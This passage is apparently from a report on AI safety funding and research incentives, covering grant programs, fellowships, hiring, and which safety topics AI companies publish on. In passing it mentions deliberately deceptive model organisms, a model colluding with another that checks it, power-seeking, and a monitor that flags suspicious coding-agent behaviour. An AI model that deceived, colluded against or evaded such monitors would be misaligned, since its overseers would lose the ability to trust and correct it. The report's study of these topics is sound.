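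An SFF round takes six to eight months, though most organizations receive a Speculation Grant within a month of its approval. SFF can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless a charity has agreed to act as fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering the grant. In 2025, three recommendations totaling $690,000, or 2% of the round, went to research led by named individuals, all through sponsors. Counting a similar program named after its lead researcher raises the share to just under 4%.

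The 2026 round also showed that a recommender's support doesn't guarantee a grant. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that, because of confusion and delays, the company had not helped some recommended applications get funded. SFF also asked nine outside organizations about 30–35 contested grants, and later had to clarify that the organizations could not approve or veto grants.

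### Regranting

On Manifund, a single regrantor can approve a grant without consulting anyone, and grants can go through in days. Applicants post public proposals, and regrantors also approach people themselves. Each regrantor relies on whatever evidence they find persuasive, which may be the proposal, earlier work or personal acquaintance.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) offers Timaeus, a safety research organization, as proof that regranting works. Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors, grew, and eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund argues that a few such successes can justify a program in which most grants achieve little. But it chose this example afterwards, while raising money, and nobody knows whether Timaeus would have found a first grant elsewhere. The case does show that a small regrant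 can help an organization grow to the point where the largest funder notices it.

Regranting can also help groups that struggle to get funding elsewhere. Manifund records that four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Lauren Mangla, one of the four, said that Lightcone "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects".

However, an applicant whom no regrantor knows or notices gets nothing. Manifund says that a good regrantor needs taste, capacity and "dealflow", meaning a steady supply of opportunities. Much of that supply is likely to come through acquaintances. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure's announcement of a forerunner of Lightcone Commons, promised about five evaluators selected for their reasoning and for networks that included applicants and their references.

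Grant-makers can have reasons other than favoritism for relying on acquaintances. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, has described projects that looked good at first but were turned down by the fund, often because of surprising private information. A grant-maker who knows nobody in the field will miss such information. But a well-connected grant-maker will hear much less about outsiders, whether favorable or unfavorable, and may treat the lack of information as a risk.

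### Why large funders make large grants

The average grant in 2025 varied greatly between funders. The table uses Manifund's figures for money and grant counts, and each average is the money divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409.3 million | 232 | $1.76 million |
| SFF | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
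| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.16 million | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 | $41,000 |

Coefficient's average grant is $1.76 million, 43 times Manifund's. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and a few huge ones can raise the average, so its typical grant is probably well below that figure.

The cost of assessing a grant explains much of this. Suppose it takes $5,000 of staff time to read a proposal, check references and complete the legal work, whatever the size of the grant. That is 12% of a $41,000 grant and 0.3% of a $1.76 million one. The number of staff is an even tighter limit. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, or about one for every five of the 2025 grants. Distributing the same money in grants of Manifund's average size would have required about 10,000 grants, or more than 230 per person, nearly one every working day. Such a funder will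 tend to favor large grantees even if it believes that small projects are just as good per dollar.

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, made a similar argument when it launched the successor fund in August 2026. It said that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders, for good reasons, don't make grants that small. It also argued that taking applications on any topic turns up projects that no funder would have thought to request.

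A funder can lower the administrative cost of each grant by checking applications less thoroughly. BlueDot had made 1,181 Rapid Grants by November 1, 2026, nearly all of them that year, averaging about $3,000 each. The application takes around 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. A mistake at that size costs little, so spending days of work on each application is hardly worthwhile.

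In September 2026, Coefficient handed its program of small grants for career development and transitions to BlueDot, an organization it already funded, and gave BlueDot more money to support the program. Individual applicants may well get faster answers as a result. However, the change only partly decentralizes their funding, because a substantial part of BlueDot's money still comes from Coefficient.

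SFF's recommended grants also grew more in size than in number. Between 2025 and 2026, their number rose 31%, from 88 to 115, while the average grant rose 41%, to about $549,000.

### Small grants for individuals

For most of the field's recent history, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for an individual to apply. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 per grant.

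The fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, shows how it assessed people with short track records. The fund gave Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student at Stanford, $40,680 for tuition. Some managers doubted the proposed research directions but didn't consider this critical, because the grant was meant to build skills. They judged Mukobi better at setting a direction independently than recent graduates of MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers. The fund also paid $1,500 for computing time on Joshua Clymer's first technical safety project, which produced a published benchmark.

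The fund generally leaned toward approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, reasoning that requiring agreement tends to select safe projects over great ones. When it considered $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering the field, the main evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it in detail weren't convinced. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

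Even so, the fund became much harder to get money from. It accepted 159 of 825 applications in this period, or 19.3%, compared with 37.4% in the period before. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher bar to a drop in funding across the field at the end of 2022, followed by the fund's own shortage of cash, which was worst around September 2023. Other open calls since then have been more selective still:

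| Program | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |

A low acceptance rate may only mean that a call was easy to enter. The grantmaking.ai round, a $1 million program housed at Manifund, provides better evidence of a shortage. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and only 33 got money, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded in that round. Some may have found money later, since Lightcone Commons imported applications from it. An unfamiliar idea can also lose even when the grant-maker likes it. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that some rejected applicants to the blog's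 grant program, which isn't limited to AI, had great ideas that the organizers couldn't evaluate deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 100–200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons. By design, most managers spent the bulk of their time on research or running organizations, and many now considered that work more valuable than assessing grants. Other funders had also set up programs for career changes and technical research.

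The third reason bears directly on independent researchers. Some of the grants the announcement's author had been most excited about went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, and these created legal complications or risks to the reputation of the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and the author had begun to consider only grants the host could easily handle. The announcement calls this a reasonable trade for the host and notes that most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble. Still, this is evidence that individuals face a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their research.

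The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it, accepts applications from individuals at any time and usually gives less than $150,000. It started with about $1 million. It aims to answer in six to eight weeks but warns that replies may take longer. None of its grants were public by November 1.

By then BlueDot had given about $9.1 million in 2026, more than the Long-Term Future Fund used to give in a year. But it doesn't replace everything the older fund did. A $3,000 Rapid Grant won't support anyone for long. BlueDot's 95 Career Transition Grants average about $59,000, with decisions in 12 days, but they are for people switching to full-time work in AI safety or biosecurity. Logan Smith's work on sparse autoencoders depended on a stipend that the Long-Term Future Fund renewed every six months for two years. BlueDot also offers Seed Grants of $20,000–200,000 for new projects and organizations,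 but it publishes no totals for these. If there is a gap, it is probably in continuing support for people who already work independently.

Lightcone Commons could fill this gap. Oliver Habryka, who runs it and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, designed it as an easier version of the S-process. The main changes, according to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), are that individuals can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor, the application has four required sections, and nobody needs a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms. Donors can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, and the next round reimburses those grants if it funds the same projects.

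Some features may work against outsiders. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, which saves time but could mean that only the initial screening team reads an unusual proposal. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except any whom donors bring. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, which is $600 on a $30,000 grant and $20,000 on a $1 million grant. If both grants take equally long to assess, evaluators have a financial incentive to focus on the larger one, although donors might stop trusting an evaluator who obviously chose grants for the fee.

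At launch, an applicant who missed the August deadline by a few days could expect to wait five months, until late January, for an answer. Lightcone now hopes to run a round every month. It expects the first round to distribute several times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its best years, but individuals are competing with organizations for the money. Lightcone had not published a list of grantees by November 1, so it is too early to say whether independent researchers are better off than they were in 2024.

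### What Good Ventures stopped funding

A strong proposal can still fail because the donor doesn't want to fund that kind of work. In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area.

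Good Ventures said it had expanded rapidly while trying to reach the rate of giving its founders wanted. Each new cause or sub-cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than it had planned for, and the work left them overstretched. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in more strongly and had time for. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them and make these fields' funding more resilient.

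The announcement didn't name the sub-causes, but some of them are known from later statements. Alexander Berger, who leads Open Philanthropy, said staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund this. By October 2025 Good Ventures had changed its position on digital minds. It was also willing to consider more right-of-center AI policy work and some smaller areas such as futurism, which implies that it had been restricting them. People in animal welfare reported that work on wild animals and invertebrates had also lost support.

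Moskovitz explained the reasons more fully in public exchanges with researchers. Energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and every controversial grant used them up. The cuts fell on areas where Moskovitz had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious. Moskovitz also didn't want to fund platforms that hosted people he strongly disliked, and had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to defer to Open Philanthropy by default.

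This is unusually direct evidence that a donor's interests and limited time can narrow what gets funded, because Good Ventures said the value of the work wasn't the reason for the cuts. The cuts were a small share of its giving, and none of the areas identified so far is multi-agent safety. But they mattered more to those affected than the 5% figure suggests, since few other donors could replace Good Ventures. One SFF recommender estimated that organizations Good Ventures wouldn't fund, or wouldn't fund fully, faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. Open Philanthropy also said it would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so the effect could reach beyond the areas Good Ventures left.

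Several people suggested that Good Ventures could give an independent grant-maker a large endowment and let it make the controversial choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He gave an example from San Francisco, where he was criticized over a controversial district attorney because a group that had received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported the attorney.

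In 2026 Moskovitz delegated some of his giving through SFF's main round, but the donors kept some control. In October SFF withdrew its recommendation for one independent researcher over public statements it found objectionable, and the donors declined to pay the rest of the grant.

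## How do jobs, prestige and publication steer researchers?

Most people who apply for an AI safety grant have already trained somewhere, found a mentor and settled on a topic. If training programs and employers mostly reward one kind of work, funders will mostly receive proposals for that kind, and even an impartial funder will fund it.

### Training programs

MATS, a common way into the field, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks. It offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and a range of nonprofits. About 2,200 people applied and roughly 120 (5.5%) received offers.

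According to MATS's analysis of that round, applicants to its empirical track, which is for people who want to run experiments, were scored 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research-skills part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who earned 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore total 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. Even a perfect mark for research skills would raise the second total only to 70.

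This is a sensible rule for a mentor who has 12 weeks to get results from a newcomer. It doesn't disadvantage a specialist in bargaining among AI agents if one of the mentors studies bargaining. But the mix of mentors then largely determines the mix of fellows. If 5 of 100 mentors worked on multi-agent safety and all mentors took equal numbers, about 6 of 120 fellows would work on it, even if a quarter of the applicants had wanted to. Some fellows later become mentors themselves, so the proportions could persist for years. This is close to Williams's model, in which newcomers join each side according to its current size. It would put any small subject at a disadvantage, whether or not it is decentralized.

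The MATS program supplies researchers to the large companies, but it also produces new small groups. According to MATS, 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded startups that are still active. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, and Timaeus both have MATS alumni among their founders.

### First jobs and pay

Most people who stay in AI safety after a fellowship work at nonprofits, according to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine programs, including MATS. It also puts the share who stay at 80%. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from quick work and case-by-case judgments about who counted.

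Anthropic recruits safety researchers through its own fellowship, which doesn't require a PhD or prior experience in machine learning. Over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at the company. When MATS followed up on the scholars who had stayed for an extension in spring 2024, most had planned to join a leading AI company, but it found no clear case of one of them doing so. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had not found a job. The two groups differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a company's own fellowship looks like a much better way into that company.

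In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what gets people hired. The strongest signal was having worked with someone the employer trusts. Few senior researchers have time to supervise, so employers are wary of bad hires and want evidence from somebody whose standards they know. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant." Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, similarly told Transformer that acquaintances need little of the vetting that strangers do.

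MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it raises money for a program that supplies such references. But its alumni describe the benefits in much the same way. In a 2025 survey, 32 said MATS had helped them mainly by improving their skills, while a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75 mentions. An independent researcher can build skills alone but will find the other three much harder to get. This puts research that is decentralized by organization at a disadvantage, whatever its topic.

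The interviews also show that technical employers currently prefer people who can quickly run experiments within an established research program. MATS suspects that the field would gain more from people who start new programs. Most of the technical organizations expected those people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Until then, a newcomer with an unfamiliar idea will probably get hired more easily by working on somebody else's. An established multi-agent group would hire the same way, so the preference hurts multi-agent safety mainly because fewer such groups exist.

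Higher pay draws researchers toward companies. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Over a five-year PhD, a student would give up the equivalent of four years of that salary, although few new graduates would start at the median. The MATS stipend works out at about $65,000 a year, and Logan Smith's grant for independent work on sparse autoencoders works out at $80,000, with no guarantee of renewal. Good comparative figures for nonprofit salaries are harder to find. These pay gaps don't depend on the research subject, since a PhD student earns the same stipend whether they study one model or a hundred.

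### Computing power and unreleased models

In practice, researchers can work on some topics only at a few employers. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Outsiders can examine such a model before release only if its developer gives them access, as some developers have done for the UK's AI Security Institute. The clearest case in the MATS interviews is turning safety research into part of a commercial product. An engineer who finds a way to reduce harmful answers, for example, also has to check that it doesn't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS concluded that nobody can study this outside the companies, which mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ.

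Access to models and computing is uneven. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Yet some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, around three and a half times what MATS offered in summer 2026. That pays for larger experiments but is far less than the cost of training a leading model.

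A lot of safety research needs neither unusual access nor a large budget. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel used a free copy of GPT-2, and anyone can have publicly available models play public goods games with one another. Access becomes an obstacle when multi-agent researchers want to know how agents from competing companies behave together in real use. They would need records from several companies, and a job at one of them would provide only part of the data. Limited access is therefore a clear disadvantage for small organizations, but its effect on research into decentralized approaches depends on the research question.

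### Which publications count

Young academics need papers at respected conferences, but many safety researchers outside universities don't, and they consider conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write papers for those places, or were too busy.

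Many of them post on LessWrong instead. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits new members who have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Independent researchers can build a reputation on LessWrong without a degree or an employer. But a university hiring committee may give that reputation little weight, and the people who hire at safety nonprofits may not read an applicant's conference papers.

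Neither system seems to reward researchers much for checking other people's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only ten papers were examined, and one person judged them, so the true rate could be as high as 28%. Small groups that lack the resources to build new systems could still do this kind of checking, which the field apparently rarely publishes.

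### The cost of studying people

Some questions about AI can be answered only by studying people, such as whether a chatbot makes its users more dependent on it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely do this. They surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 of them. Among the respondents, 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (on AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions. Most respondents came through a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, about 71% worked in universities, and over 90% were in North America or Europe.

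In every discipline, respondents wanted to do more research with people than they were doing. Technical researchers preferred this kind of research less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated less with other disciplines.

Bo and colleagues conclude that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study with people can cost hundreds of thousands. One interviewee put a computational paper at less than $1,000. Another had planned a study of how people interact with AI, using methods from neuroscience, and estimated it would cost $300,000. That study never happened because the interviewee lost a major grant.

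The ratio of 300 to 1 comes from two people's estimates and shouldn't be taken as typical. Neuroscience is an expensive way to study people, and surveys of ordinary internet users cost far less. The $1,000 figure also looks low next to the $12,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing, and it almost certainly excludes salaries. But the direction of the difference is believable, and time matters as well as money. An interviewee described a colleague who wanted to abandon large human studies for benchmarks, which give a good result within a few months.

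Respondents also rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 for no impact to 4 for a high impact:

| Obstacle to research with people | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

This is evidence that prestige is not the main thing holding such research back, but it clearly matters a lot to some people. One student's adviser cared only about benchmarks and building more capable AI, so the student planned to pursue other interests within a PhD that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. The averages may also understate the pressure, because a researcher who gave up human studies years ago for career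 reasons, and no longer misses them, would report little impact today.

The study only partly concerns decentralization by subject. Fieldwork that compares communities with different aims counts, but a laboratory experiment on how people use one chatbot doesn't. Both are expensive, so a funder that wanted more of either would have to make larger grants as well as dropping a preference for technical work.

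### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Researchers who study present harms such as bias and unfair treatment usually call their field AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often these researchers write papers with safety researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers out of 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 2,874 were on safety, 2,959 were on ethics and 609 mixed the two.

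Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half if the same people had paired up at random. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. That figure was 21.5% when the study's researchers assigned the labels at random.

The overall figure of 83.1% for collaborations within each group probably overstates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used terms from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own group. Those two percentages give 83.1% overall if every author counts as either safety or ethics, so the calculation seems to have left out the authors who used both fields' terms or put each of them in one group.

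Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the same groups still lie on 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of this concentration would exist without a divide between the fields, because a few people in the network have a huge number of co-authors.

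The separation between the fields doesn't necessarily put ethics researchers at a disadvantage. The two fields published almost equal numbers of papers, so ethics researchers don't appear to be short of places to publish. The analysis also provides little evidence about multi-agent safety, because it sorts papers into safety and ethics, and a paper on colluding AI agents could belong to either group.

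### Academic prestige for multi-agent research

Universities may be one place where decentralized approaches have an advantage. Computer scientists have held an annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, AAMAS, since 2002. Economists have studied strategic interaction for much longer, and John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for their work on it. A PhD student who studies how software agents bargain can publish at an established conference, find specialists to judge the work, and apply for faculty jobs in a recognized field, while someone who wants to invent a new approach to aligning superintelligence has nothing comparable.

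Roytburg and Miller's 12 conferences don't include AAMAS, one of the most obvious places to look for multi-agent research. Estimates of how much multi-agent research exists would therefore miss the papers published there if they relied on these counts.

However, the prestige is for multi-agent research in general, most of which isn't about preventing serious harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed safety papers, collected up to November 2023, and sorted the risks they covered into eight types, including noisy data, attacks on a model, unsafe exploration and lack of monitoring. None of the eight is specifically about AI systems interacting with each other. The review may have missed some relevant papers because it searched for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", which a paper on cooperation between agents might not contain. Still,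 the finding suggests that academics who study interacting agents and academics who study safety have often been different people.

The two groups may therefore reward the same person differently. A strong record at AAMAS should help with a university job, but less with an application to a MATS mentor who studies how to monitor a single model and might see it as adjacent or distant experience. So academic incentives poorly explain any shortage of multi-agent safety research, and incentives inside the safety field explain it better.

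### The next grant

Researchers who stay outside companies and universities soon have to raise money again. In the MATS alumni survey, about 77% of respondents from the older cohorts (4.0 to 6.1) had received funding after the program, compared with about 25% from the newer ones (7.0 to 8.1). The newer alumni had less time to apply, and more of them may have gone straight into salaried jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund was also shrinking during those years, so some probably found it harder to get a grant. The survey had only 106 usable responses, mostly from engaged alumni, and its results can't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

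The things that help with a first job also help with a grant, so a trusted mentor's recommendation can improve a researcher's chances of getting both. In its report on the interviews, MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations without which it couldn't run its next programs. Three of the field's larger funders therefore help decide who gets trained as well as whose research gets funded, which makes funding more centralized than a list of research grants would suggest.

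Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) closely studied the AI safety community's practices in their ethnography, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They examined four connected activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Someone might discover the field through a student group, read its forums, take its career advice and join an AI company while still following the forums' research. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a single community, whose members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

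Money can also bring in people who don't share those ideas. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that some saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donor's wider aims. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Ahmed is a critic of the field who thinks policymakers should focus on more tractable problems, but these specific observations don't depend on that view.

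Navaie later infers from the ethnography a risk of "epistemic monoculture", meaning that a close community might come to think alike, and argues for stricter rules on transparency and outside checks. The worry is reasonable, but the fact that people share forums, funders and career advisers doesn't show how much they agree. Dan Hendrycks is well connected in the field and still called its enthusiasm for interpretability misguided. Finding out whether the network narrows research would require following newcomers for several years and comparing the topics they wanted to study when they arrived with the ones they ended up working on.

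## Which safety research do AI companies choose to do?

Researchers who join an AI company mostly work on what the company wants studied. Companies rarely reveal how they divide their safety budgets between topics, so the best evidence is the papers they publish.

### 80 papers from three companies

The most detailed count is now two years old. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. (This is Zoe Williams, not the Andy Williams who proposed decentralized collective intelligence.) They looked for technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 categories:

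| Category | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model computes internally | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
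| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model report what it actually believes | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find different ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
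| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are on human feedback or interpretability. None are on multi-agent safety, the only category that is mainly about several AI systems.

### What a company gains

Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives a company might have to do each kind of research. A good reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, some research helps a company comply with regulation, and some makes its products more useful.

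AI companies have three reasons to work on training models with human feedback. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A chatbot trained this way is less likely to insult a customer, which protects the company's reputation. It is also less likely to produce hate speech or criminal advice that a regulator might prohibit. The largest gain is in usefulness, because the model responds to what the user is asking for instead of just continuing the text.

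These gains don't extend to the whole category, so even the most popular category can contain neglected research. For example, debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, is mostly not ready for use in products. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to prefer methods that bring benefits sooner.

Companies have weaker reputational and regulatory incentives to work on multi-agent safety. People know whom to blame when one company's model causes harm, but if trading agents from three companies crash a market together, each company can blame the other two, so none has much reputation to gain from preventing the crash. The difficulty of assigning responsibility also makes it hard for regulators to write effective rules. Competitors might also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. Usefulness is the one incentive that favors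 this research, since a company that sells agents needs them to interact well with other agents.

Interpretability fits this analysis poorly. Most customers won't notice progress in it, the benefits to products are indirect, and companies might fear that it would hasten burdensome regulation. It was still the second-largest category. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the reason might be Anthropic's history and values, since Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 papers. But their analysis deliberately leaves out the values of a company's leaders and staff, so it will tend to miss research that a company does because its people think it matters.

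### What the count missed

The count covers only published papers, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research private. Publishing a defense can help attackers, and publishing a method that improves a product helps competitors. Delaney and colleagues analyzed incentives partly to compensate for this gap.

Each paper also appears in only one category. A paper on whether one model would collude with another that is supposed to check it could reasonably count as human feedback, control or multi-agent safety.

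The search missed many papers. It covered papers that the companies' websites linked to, plus preprints with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024) that it had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. At most 7 of the 19 interpretability papers came from outside Anthropic. If all 7 were DeepMind's and the search missed another 7, interpretability's share would rise to 30%, still behind human feedback at 36%. But Conmy also thought the human feedback category was far too broad, and a narrower definition could have put interpretability first. In the comments on *IAPS*, Delaney accepted that the search was limited but declined to add the missing papers, because adding them for only one company would make the comparison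 inconsistent.

The 0% for multi-agent safety is even less reliable. Delaney and colleagues cite several relevant DeepMind papers that their search missed, including work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. Adding the four that date from 2022 or 2023 would give multi-agent safety 4 of 84 papers, or 5%, slightly more than honest AI or power-seeking. Some of them are about cooperation in general, though, and may not belong in a count of safety research. I think the zero means that companies rarely presented their multi-agent research as safety research, not that they did none.

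### The forecast, two years later

Delaney and colleagues forecast that three categories might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, civil society, philanthropists or academics:

- **Model organisms of misalignment.** Publicizing a deliberately deceptive model could alarm people and strengthen the case for regulation. A company that had demonstrated a danger in its own research might also be more liable if the danger later caused harm.
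- **Multi-agent safety.** Companies would become more interested as they released more agents, but the difficulty of assigning blame might remain.
- **Safety by design.** This research takes a long time and would mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models.

I found no newer count that uses the same categories, so I can't check the forecast number by number. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which counts company papers relevant to extreme risks but doesn't sort them by topic. In 2025 Anthropic published 20, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 9 each. Anthropic's share of the three companies' papers rose from about a third in 2023 to just over half in 2025, so its preferences now strongly affect any total. The index includes no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

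The index also lists the topics on which companies mentor outside researchers, and these suggest that the forecast was wrong about model organisms. Anthropic's fellowship includes the topic, as do the MATS streams run by staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mentoring isn't the same as publishing, but a company avoiding a topic for legal reasons would be unlikely to train people in it. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic pioneered this research and might continue it against its incentives. As with interpretability, incentives alone predicted Anthropic's choices poorly.

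Control also appears on these lists, although the 2024 count found no company papers on it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI now uses a form of control in which a model reviews the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and alerts the company to suspicious behavior.

None of the lists mentions multi-agent safety.

The forecast has held up best for safety by design, though the evidence covers the whole field and not just companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, a branch of safety by design that tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization mathematically, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers may not have fallen, however. The 2020 percentages would fit a total as small as 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, and 0.6%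 of 1,000 papers in 2025 would also be six. The field has certainly grown. *Brainrot* (2026) found over 2,000 safety papers, broadly defined, at leading AI conferences in 2025, compared with about 600 in 2022.

Company incentives can't fully explain the decline of agent foundations research either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once one of its main supporters, also moved away because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time.

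### Google DeepMind's case for multi-agent safety

The strongest evidence against the forecast for multi-agent safety comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by five of its researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that most safety methods assume AGI will first appear as a single system, which its developer could test, correct and safeguard before release.

Tomašev and colleagues think AGI might instead emerge as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable alone. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce separately. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. They expect economic incentives to favor such arrangements, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and a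 cheap specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards also make agents easier to combine.

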